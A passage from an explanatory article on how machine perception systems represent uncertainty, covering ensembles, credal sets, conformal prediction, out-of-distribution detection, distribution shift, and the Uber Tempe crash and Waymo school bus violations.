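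Even exact inference can only compare the models in the chosen family. If none of them is any good, the posterior may still concentrate on the least bad one. For an ensemble of $M$ networks, *Position* derives an upper limit of $\log M$ on the epistemic term, or 2.3 bits for five networks, however strange the input. More seriously, the term is close to zero if all the networks are confidently wrong in the same way, because it measures only how much they disagree and can't show that a better model is missing from the ensemble. In a test with five networks trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, photographs of house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic term was not systematically higher than that of familiar images.

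Agreement can also be a product of training. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, trained ensembles of eight small networks on a simulated problem with a hidden switch, equally likely to be in either position. The switch determined the labels in one region, apart from 10% noise. The only data available for inferring its position came from another region, where the labels were coin flips unrelated to it. The true epistemic uncertainty about a label in the switch's region stayed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The ensembles' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after long training, because every network had learned to output the same 50% prediction. So when the ensemble at the kerb is unanimous, the outcome might be truly unpredictable, or one well-chosen observation might settle it.

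Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, even when it is computed exactly. A learner that knows nothing is usually represented as regarding every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The decomposition assigns 0.72 bits of this learner's uncertainty to the aleatoric term and only 0.28 to the epistemic term. An ensemble split between 20% and 80% gets almost exactly the same result, even though it has narrowed $p$ to two possibilities. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance, and they ask whether a probability distribution can represent ignorance at all.

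### Sets of probability distributions

A *credal set* represents ignorance by keeping many probability distributions without weighting them. For a yes-or-no question it is usually a range, such as "between 17% and 83%". Simeone gives a way of building one from data. The inputs are $n$ past cases with the same observation and a small accepted risk $\delta$ that the set will miss the true distribution. The procedure counts how often each of the $K$ possible states occurred, then keeps every distribution within a distance $r$ of those frequencies, where

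$$r = \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With two states, the distance is the difference in probability. With $\delta$ at 5%, if 10 of 20 similar shapes were pedestrians, $r$ is 0.33 and the output is a range from 17% to 83%. If 1,000 of 2,000 were pedestrians, the range is 47% to 53%. A single estimate would be 50% both times. With only eight cases, evenly split, the range is 0% to 100%, which fairly reflects how little eight cases can rule out at that level of caution.

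The range protects against overestimating an action's average payoff. Simeone points out that an estimate based on the raw frequencies is too high about half the time. The worst average payoff over the credal set exceeds the true average with a probability of at most $\delta$.

This method needs a lot of data. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many cases, all with the same observation, but no two camera frames are identical. An engineer can group similar frames, but the range then describes the group, and the reference class problem returns. The system also needs a rule for choosing an action given the range, such as preparing for the worst distribution in the set. If the range is wide, that rule can make the system extremely cautious.

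### Should ignorance have a precise probability?

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should ever hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. One argument for ranges is that a single probability can depend on how the possibilities are listed. If a system knows nothing about a shape and divides its belief evenly between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian", it gives a pedestrian 50%. If the list is instead "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "bin bag", it gives a pedestrian 33%, even though it has learned nothing new. A range from 0% to 100% is the same under either list. It also distinguishes complete ignorance from knowing that the outcomes are equally likely, which Wimmer and colleagues say a uniform distribution cannot do.

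Subjectivists reply that one kind of probability is enough. *It's all in your head* (2026) sets out their view that a probability is a rational degree of belief, whether the doubt comes from ignorance or from chance, and cites a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that connects the two. On this view, a fair coin differs from a coin of unknown bias in how belief responds to evidence. Suppose someone is certain that the first coin is fair and considers every bias of the second equally plausible. They initially give each coin a 50% chance of heads. If each then lands heads ten times running, they still give the first coin 50% but now give the second $11/12$, or 92%. The full distribution over biases represented their ignorance about the second coin from the start, although the 50% figure did not.

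Using a range of probabilities can also lead an agent to refuse a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), imagined two bets on the same event, offered one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But suppose an agent's range for the event is 10% to 80% and it judges each bet by its worst expected payoff. Those payoffs are −$5 and −$7.50, so the agent refuses both bets. It could avoid this by evaluating the two bets as one plan, but then its response to the second bet would depend on its earlier choice about the first.

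Learning can also widen a range, an effect called *dilation*. For example, you might know that a coin is fair but know nothing about an unrelated claim, so your probability is 50% for heads and anywhere from 0% to 100% for the claim. A reliable friend who has seen the coin land then tells you that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Your probability for heads must now equal your probability for the claim, so it widens from 50% to the full range of 0% to 100%. Defenders of ranges can accept this because the coin's result is now tied to something you know nothing about, but it is uncomfortable that true information can leave an agent with less to act on.

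For machines, the subjectivists seem to have the stronger argument wherever engineers can defend a prior. A probability distribution over possible biases represents ignorance and still gives a definite ranking of actions. But the prior for a large neural network is mostly a technical convenience, and few people would defend it as anyone's considered belief. A range built from 20 real cases at least has a stated guarantee.

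### Conformal prediction with 99 cases

*Conformal prediction* produces a list of possible states, called a prediction set, and guarantees how often the list will contain the true one. It does not describe the probability of each state. It works with any trained classifier, and it also needs a chosen error rate and some calibration cases with known answers that were not used in training. With an error rate of 10%, the list will contain the true state at least 90% of the time.

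The method gives each calibration case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A low score means the classifier gave the true class a high probability. The method then sorts the 99 scores and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. The true class of a new case is unknown, so the method scores every class as if it were the true one and includes in the prediction set each class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

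If the threshold is 0.80, for example, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 20%. The classifier that gave an upright shape 67% for "pedestrian", 24% for "bicycle" and 9% for "bin bag" would produce the set {pedestrian, bicycle}.

The 90th score is the right one because of the new case. Suppose it is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that all orders in which the 100 cases could have arrived are equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The new case's true-class score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, if there are no ties. The set misses the true class only if that score is above the 90th smallest calibration score, which means a rank of 91 or more. Ten ranks out of 100 qualify, so the probability of a miss is exactly 10%. Ties can only make it lower. In general, for $n$ calibration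 cases and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and

$$P\bigl(s_{\text{new}} \in C(o_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(o_{\text{new}})$ is the prediction set. Nothing here depends on the classifier being accurate or calibrated. A poor one just tends to produce longer lists.

The probability in this guarantee is taken over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new case. Once an engineer has collected a particular set of 99 calibration cases, the threshold is fixed, and the long-run success rate may be somewhat above or below 90%. Without ties, this rate varies between sets of 99 with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 calibration cases, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points.

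A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds only on average across all kinds of case. Simeone contrasts it with the stronger requirement that the set contain the true state 90% of the time for each observation. Suppose that of 1,000 new cases, 900 are in daylight and 100 at night, and the sets miss the true state in 45 of the daylight cases and 55 of the night ones. The overall success rate is the guaranteed 90%, but the rate is 95% by day and 45% at night. This can easily happen with a single threshold, because the daylight cases largely determine its value. If 1 case in 100 shows a person pushing a bicycle, the sets could miss the true state in every such case and still meet the guarantee.

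Separate thresholds for day and night would fix the problem in this example, since the same argument about ranks applies within each group. But each group then needs its own calibration cases, and, as with multicalibration, the guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody thought to specify. Under distribution shift, even the average guarantee may no longer hold, because the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones.

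A prediction set also doesn't show why it is long or short. If the classifier's probabilities are ensemble averages, the unanimous and divided ensembles produce the same set at the same threshold. A rule that ignored the image and listed every class nine times out of ten, and no classes the tenth time, would also produce sets that contain the true class 90% of the time, so the length of the sets has to be checked separately.

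### The dispute over the aleatoric-epistemic split

The decomposition into two terms is mathematically correct, but researchers dispute whether the terms measure what their names suggest. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the aleatoric term only estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and that the estimate can be very bad. They found large errors even with simple models that allowed exact Bayesian inference, because a model with little data poorly simulates the data it has not yet seen. They also argue that the amount of reducible uncertainty is undefined until someone specifies a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data.

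Experiments support the complaint that estimates do not cleanly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available examples. In three out of four cases, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in the images does not depend on how many of them a network has seen. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, cites Mucsányi and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates carried nearly the same information.

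Sale and colleagues (2026) give the main defence of the distinction, which *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarizes. They argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty always depends on a stated modelling setup, which specifies whether the data, the measured features or the class of models may change. The same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. For example, how to classify a car's uncertainty about a pedestrian can depend on whether the car records the pedestrian's gaze. On this view, the critics have refuted particular formulas but not the distinction itself.

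*Subjective Risk Decomposition* accepts the terms for reducible and irreducible uncertainty, provided that whoever uses them names the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. In one experiment, very small networks stayed more uncertain than they should have been even with 20,000 training examples. Larger networks removed the excess, which would usually be interpreted as noise because more data did not help. In another experiment, more data made an overconfident model more uncertain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth, so a fall in uncertainty is not in itself a sign of learning.

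Young raises a sharper version of the problem. Without the noise, the hidden-switch example has one bit of uncertainty, and the decomposition classifies all of it as epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as what more training data would remove. But a single example from the informative region would remove all of this uncertainty, and no amount of data from the uninformative region would remove any, so the formula and the definition cannot both be right. One can reply that "more data" always meant data of a suitable kind, and Young grants that most practitioners would say so if asked. Young's objection is that many of their systems respond to a high epistemic score by collecting more of the same data.

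The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both make the split depend on what someone can change, and neither would trust an epistemic score without that information. Young's example shows why engineers need it. If a car has trained only on daylight images, a million more may not reduce its uncertainty about night scenes at all, but a few thousand night images could remove most of it.

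## How perception misclassifies objects and situations

A perception system can overlook an object, mislabel it, or label it correctly but miss something important about it. These errors have different causes, and a good uncertainty estimate helps much more with some than with others.

When a detector overlooks an object, the cause is often a score threshold. A typical detector proposes many candidate objects in each frame, scores them and discards those below the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and a pedestrian in a dark coat scores 45%, the forecasting step receives the same input as it would for an empty road. A lower threshold would keep the pedestrian, but also more shadows and reflections.

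A wrong label means the detector found the object but put it in the wrong class. A child crouching at the kerb has roughly the outline of a bin bag. If the detector labels the child as one, software that predicts bin bags will stay still won't prepare for the child to run.

A label can also switch back and forth when the evidence has hardly changed. Suppose the probability of "pedestrian" goes from 51% to 48% to 52% over three frames, and "bicycle" has the remaining probability. The top label changes twice, and so does the forecast if the software bases it on the label. The Uber software's label for the woman in Tempe changed repeatedly in this way.

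Sometimes an object belongs to none of the classes the system knows. For example, a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*).

Finally, a system can label an object correctly but misread the situation. A car might recognise a school bus but miss the flashing red lights or extended stop arm that require traffic to stop. A similar error may explain why Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses, although the US regulator was still investigating the causes in November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

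### Why the confidence can be high

The dog gets a confident label because softmax divides 100% among the known classes and leaves nothing for "none of these". If the network scores the dog 5 for "truck" and 1 for "car", softmax turns those scores into 98% and 2%. Scores of −5 and −9 would give the same result, because only the difference between them matters. A dog that looks very little like a truck, and even less like a car, can therefore get 98% for "truck". The 98% is best read as the probability of a truck *given that the object is a car or a truck*.

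Li and colleagues add that training rewarded the network only for learning features that separate cars from trucks, not those that distinguish dogs. A dog may happen to share some of these features with trucks, and the networks in an ensemble may all misclassify it as a truck.

In the school bus case, however, the classifier's high confidence is justified. It gives "school bus" a probability of 99.9%, and the object is a school bus. The mistake is about whether traffic must stop, which that probability does not measure. If the software has a separate detector for stop arms, a low score from it might reveal some doubt. Otherwise, no number in the system represents that doubt, and even perfect calibration of the bus classifier would not help.

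### Reading a confusion matrix

A *confusion matrix* counts how often a classifier gives each label to objects of each true class. Here is an invented test of 1,000 objects near the kerb, with the true classes in rows and the detector's labels in columns:

| | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled bicycle | Labelled static object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 30 | 4 | 16 | 50 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 45 | 2 | 50 |
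| Static object | 7 | 3 | 890 | 900 |

The correct labels, on the diagonal, add up to 965, so the accuracy is 96.5%. But in the top row, only 30 of the 50 pedestrians were labelled correctly, a *recall* of 60%. In the first column, 30 of the 40 "pedestrian" labels were right, a *precision* of 75%. The most dangerous errors are the 16 pedestrians labelled as static objects, because the software will predict that they stay where they are. These errors barely affect the accuracy because they make up only 1.6% of the test, and a program that labelled everything a static object would still be 90% accurate.

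Suppose engineers adjust the detector to use the label "pedestrian" more readily. It now labels 46 pedestrians correctly, 2 as bicycles and 2 as static objects, but it also labels 60 static objects as pedestrians. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 92.8%, although most people would prefer to cross the road in front of this version. Average recall across the three classes ranks the second version higher, at 92% compared with 83% for the first. But this average still treats labelling a pedestrian "bicycle" as equally bad as labelling one "static object". Distinguishing between them requires assigning a loss to each kind of error.

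The matrix leaves out several of the errors described above. Overlooked objects appear only if it has an extra column for "nothing detected", and dogs have a row only if the test included them. The school bus with its stop arm out counts as correct because the matrix records only object labels.

### Distribution shift and its kinds

Even a complete matrix describes only the test cases. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it now encounters. Types of distribution shift differ in which probabilities change.

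In *covariate shift*, the observations change but their correct labels do not. Fog or a new camera alters the image of a pedestrian, and she is still a pedestrian. In *prevalence shift*, the states become more or less common. An alarm from the earlier obstacle detector meant a 9% chance of an obstacle when 1 frame in 1,000 contained one. On a road where 1 frame in 100 does, the same 99% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate give

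$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = 50\%$$

A system that still reports 9% is now badly miscalibrated, although its sensors work exactly as before.

*Concept shift* changes what an observation means. A flashing green traffic light gives drivers priority to turn left in Ontario, but in British Columbia it means that pedestrians control the signal. *Semantic shift* introduces classes that were not on the list, such as the dog.

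Real dataset shifts often involve several changes at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts. In their chest X-ray task, the scanner, patient population and disease prevalence all changed together.

### What happens to accuracy and calibration

The standard early study is Ovadia, Nado and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted photographs in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each, and found that accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion increased. For small photographs in ten classes, the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ordinary network was at least 0.288 in the worst quarter of the distorted sets. Temperature scaling lowered that figure to 0.180, and an ensemble of ten networks to 0.110.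 On a set of advertising data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. With most methods, networks trained only on handwritten digits also made highly confident predictions when given images of letters.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some recent image classifiers were *under*confident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. As distortion increased, these classifiers became less accurate but better calibrated, because the distortion raised their confidence relative to their accuracy and partly cancelled the initial underconfidence.

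This also explains why recalibration can backfire. Suppose a network is 9 points underconfident on clear images, and heavy distortion moves it 10 points towards overconfidence. It ends up 1 point overconfident if left alone, but 10 points overconfident if engineers first correct it on clear images. Hekler and colleagues observed the same pattern in the EVA network, whose ECE under the heaviest distortion was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without. The newer networks' advantage did not extend to distorted photographs of skin lesions, where calibration error rose along with the error rate, as in the older studies.

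The most encouraging results come from Roschewitz and colleagues, who found that classifiers built from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. Ensembles of these pretrained classifiers worked best. Improving calibration under shift often worsened calibration on ordinary cases, so engineers may have to choose which to favour.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, most of them pretrained, on satellite images. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called *features*, from which a small classifier assigns a label. Average accuracy was 84% on clear images, 34% under moderate simulated cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since the heaviest cloud covers the whole image and may hide the answer. Nearly every encoder also became more overconfident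 as the cloud thickened, which is harder to excuse. A system that deferred only its low-confidence cases would therefore have deferred almost none of the cloudy images.

Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles fixed this. The ensemble members shared one encoder and differed only in the small classifier, which probably limited how much they could disagree. Tests on clear images were little help in choosing an encoder, because calibration rankings on clear images were almost unrelated to those under moderate cloud. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. Their features changed less as the images deteriorated, which might explain why their confidence stayed high.

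### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system that cannot classify an input correctly might still detect that the input is unfamiliar, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*, and then slow down or ask for help. A detector gives each input a familiarity score, and two measures of its performance are common. The first is the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. The second, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

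The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar images is the classifier's own confidence, measured by its top softmax probability. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports results for a ConvNeXt classifier on standard sets of unfamiliar images. With a threshold on this probability, the classifier accepted as familiar 74% of images from classes similar to the known ones and 72% of images from very different classes. GEN, which uses the whole set of probabilities, lowered these figures to 59% and 47%. Energy uses the raw scores directly because softmax discards their overall level. It was the worst of the four methods tested with this classifier, accepting 91% and 96%.

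Other detectors measure distance in feature space. They find the average features $\mu_c$ of each known class $c$ and the typical spread of features around those averages, which a matrix $\Sigma$ describes. For an input with features $f$, the *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class is the square root of

$$\min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations between a value and the nearest class average. If that average is 10, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away when the standard deviation is 2, but only one when it is 6.

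Distance-based detection can work extremely well. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on one group of image tests, using features from DINOv3, a family of large pretrained networks. But distance only helps if the features separate new inputs from known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell a dog from a cat.

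### Inputs that look ordinary and mean something new

Objects outside the known classes are hardest to detect when they closely resemble a known class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of such cases from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test contains 655 photographs that were assigned to one of these classes but show something outside all 1,000. For example, a Denison barb, which is a freshwater fish, is labelled as an electric ray.

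One strong classifier, paired with the best of 21 detectors for each set of unfamiliar images, accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs as familiar. It accepted 16.9% of NINCO, a carefully checked set of unfamiliar objects, and 65.0% of the new set. The best of eight classifiers on the new set, a large DINOv3 network, still accepted 64.4%, although the DINOv3 family scored almost perfectly on the easier tests. The new images are hard by design, since they had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. Still, a detector's score on obviously strange images is a poor guide to how it handles these.

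Published scores can also be too high. Some detectors are trained on examples of unfamiliar images, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) instead held whole collections out of training. For a simple detector trained on the full set of features, the AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.917 with ImageNet classifiers. With classifiers for a smaller set of 100 classes, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score not trained on unfamiliar images. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate the scores in this way.

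Adding an "unknown" class has the same problem. Engineers have to train that class on examples, and no set of examples covers everything else in the world. Li and colleagues argue that an extra class therefore doesn't solve the underlying problem.

*Vision-language models*, which learn from images paired with text, allow a more flexible version. Such a model can compare a photograph with the names of the known classes and with a long list of other names, and reject it if the other names fit better. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists. These are the results for SigLIP2, the best model in the test:

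| Other names supplied | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary database | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, generated by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 6.0% |

The last row shows that SigLIP2 can distinguish most of these objects from the known classes when given the right word for each. The method is not usable as a detector, however, because it requires knowing in advance which objects will appear.

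### Categories fixed before the circumstances arise

Designers of autonomous systems choose the classes, thresholds and test cases before the system encounters the situations it will have to handle. The difference between what they know then and what the situation turns out to be is the *design-time knowledge gap*. Popular dilemmas about driverless cars, such as which of two people the car should hit, ignore this gap by assuming that the car can identify exactly who is in front of it. When something fits no category, a human driver can reconsider on the spot, but a driverless car has to rely on its designers' earlier choices.

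Even if designers foresee a scene perfectly, they can't be certain what a car will perceive in it, partly because the car's own computing speed can vary. Computers slow down to avoid overheating, so on a hot day a car may have less time to analyse the same scene and may classify it less well.

The gap matters less when the right action doesn't depend on the category. A car can brake for a large solid object in its lane without classifying it. Categories matter more for predicting whether the object will move, and for interpreting signals such as a raised hand or a stop arm, which matter only because of what they mean. Engineers can also add a category after an incident and update every car, but this doesn't help the first car that encounters the case.

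General-purpose vision-language models narrow the gap because they have learned about far more things than any engineering team would list. Waymo, for example, uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to help interpret rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. But the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes even extremely large models as "fundamentally bounded by their training data".

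The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* results probably overstate the remaining gap for driving. More than half of the photographs show a close relative of a known class, such as another breed or species, and such distinctions rarely matter to a car. The tested models also only matched images to names they were given. A model that writes its own descriptions might produce a name missing from that list. The team gave its annotators such descriptions as evidence but did not test them as a detector.

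Training the software to recognize more kinds of objects would not necessarily prevent Waymo's school bus violations. Most of the incidents Reuters reported happened after Waymo had updated the software to deal with stop arms.

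## Three recorded cases of misread circumstances

Accident investigators sometimes publish enough detail to trace how a misreading arose and why nothing stopped it from causing harm. They did so for the Uber crash in Tempe and for the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988. The investigations into Waymo's school bus violations are still open, but public records already show two separate ways a car came to drive past a bus.

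### Tempe, March 2018

The woman who died in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the Uber car approached her at about 45 mph. The final accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
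|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
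| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Software needs at least two of an object's positions to work out which way it is moving. Uber's software stored each object's past positions, its *tracking history*, but stopped using them whenever the object's label changed. It then treated the object as new and usually predicted that it would stay where it was. If the label lasted, as "vehicle" did at 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had a short history again, but it still assumed that a vehicle would follow its lane. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". The forecast therefore alternated between staying still and following the lane, both of which were wrong, and it did not place the woman in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

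Uber's software never applied the label "pedestrian", which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Under Bayes' rule, a state with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior probability of zero, whatever the sensors detect. The software may not have worked exactly this way, but the effect was much the same. Yet the city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in 24 hours in June 2018, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

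Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned goals to pedestrians only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that a pedestrian would cross only from their measured speed, and only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian.

A correct forecast could have let the car stop in time until about 2.3 seconds before impact. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and let the deceleration rise by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 44.6 mph, it would have taken about 42 metres to stop: 26 while the braking built up and another 16 at full braking. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 48 metres away. It could still have stopped within Uber's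 limits if it had begun braking in the next 0.3 seconds.

### What made the error fatal

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had forecast a collision that it could no longer prevent by steering or braking within its limits. Uber had defined this as an emergency, in which the software would suppress braking for one second. During that second, it was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path, unless the operator in the driver's seat took over first.

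Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. That concern was reasonable, because false alarms are common when hazards are rare, and needless braking makes a rear-end collision more likely. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though drivers also run into the backs of ordinary cars.

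Uber's implementation made the delay much harder to justify. The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began, although she was the main safeguard during it. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car slowed from 43 to about 40 mph during the delay, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

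Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and found that it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

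Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But the result is physically plausible. The police calculated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres, roughly its distance from her 1.2 seconds before impact, when Uber's software began its wait. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than 39 mph.

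The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors.

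That order is debatable, because Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown inattention. Its design also required the operator to react within a second, even though the operator usually had nothing to do, and people who supervise reliable machines tend to stop watching them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during autonomous driving and put a second operator back in the car. None of these changes requires a more accurate classifier. The classification error started the sequence, but several design choices each removed a chance to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

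### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the company's school bus violations to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars have features that keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car that had correctly stopped or begun to stop for a school bus would sometimes conclude that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

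The federal investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, which NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. Then it drove around the front, close to where children were getting off, and down the full length of the other side.

Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between November 5 and November 17, and filed the recall on December 10. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district counted 19 violations and wrote that five had happened after Waymo assured it, in a November 5 letter, that software updates were in place. In one of them, a student was still in the road as the car drove past the bus. Some of the cars in these five cases may not yet have had the update, since the rollout took until November 17. Waymo said its fixes were sufficient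 and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a clear morning and a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car asked a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the driver behind it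 followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

Until that reply, the car had performed well by stopping and sending a request for help. The human assistant who answered made the error, and the NTSB has not yet explained why.

A human answer is still only evidence. Suppose the car had put the probability of active signals at 90%, and remote assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

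$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

With these invented figures, there would still be a 16% chance that children were boarding. If assistants were wrong 10% of the time, perhaps because the video was poor, the chance would be 50%. Software that treats the reply as final discards all the evidence from its own sensors. Whether Waymo's software did this is not public, but the car acted as if it had.

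The recall could not have prevented what happened on January 12. It corrected software that prioritized getting out of a bus's way, but the car moved that day because a person had told it that the signals were off.

### Did the correction work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA cites "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" occurred after November 17, 2025. The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations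 since March".

The correction may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is several times as long. Suppose that 40 of 100 incidents happened in those two months and 60 in the next eight school months. The monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 7.5. Waymo was also driving about two million miles a week by October 2025, and a growing fleet would meet more buses.

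The filing does show that the violations continued, contrary to what Waymo implied in its assurances in late 2025. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it looks, because a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation and schools were closed for much of the summer. By mid-November 2026, neither agency had published a conclusion about what caused the later incidents.

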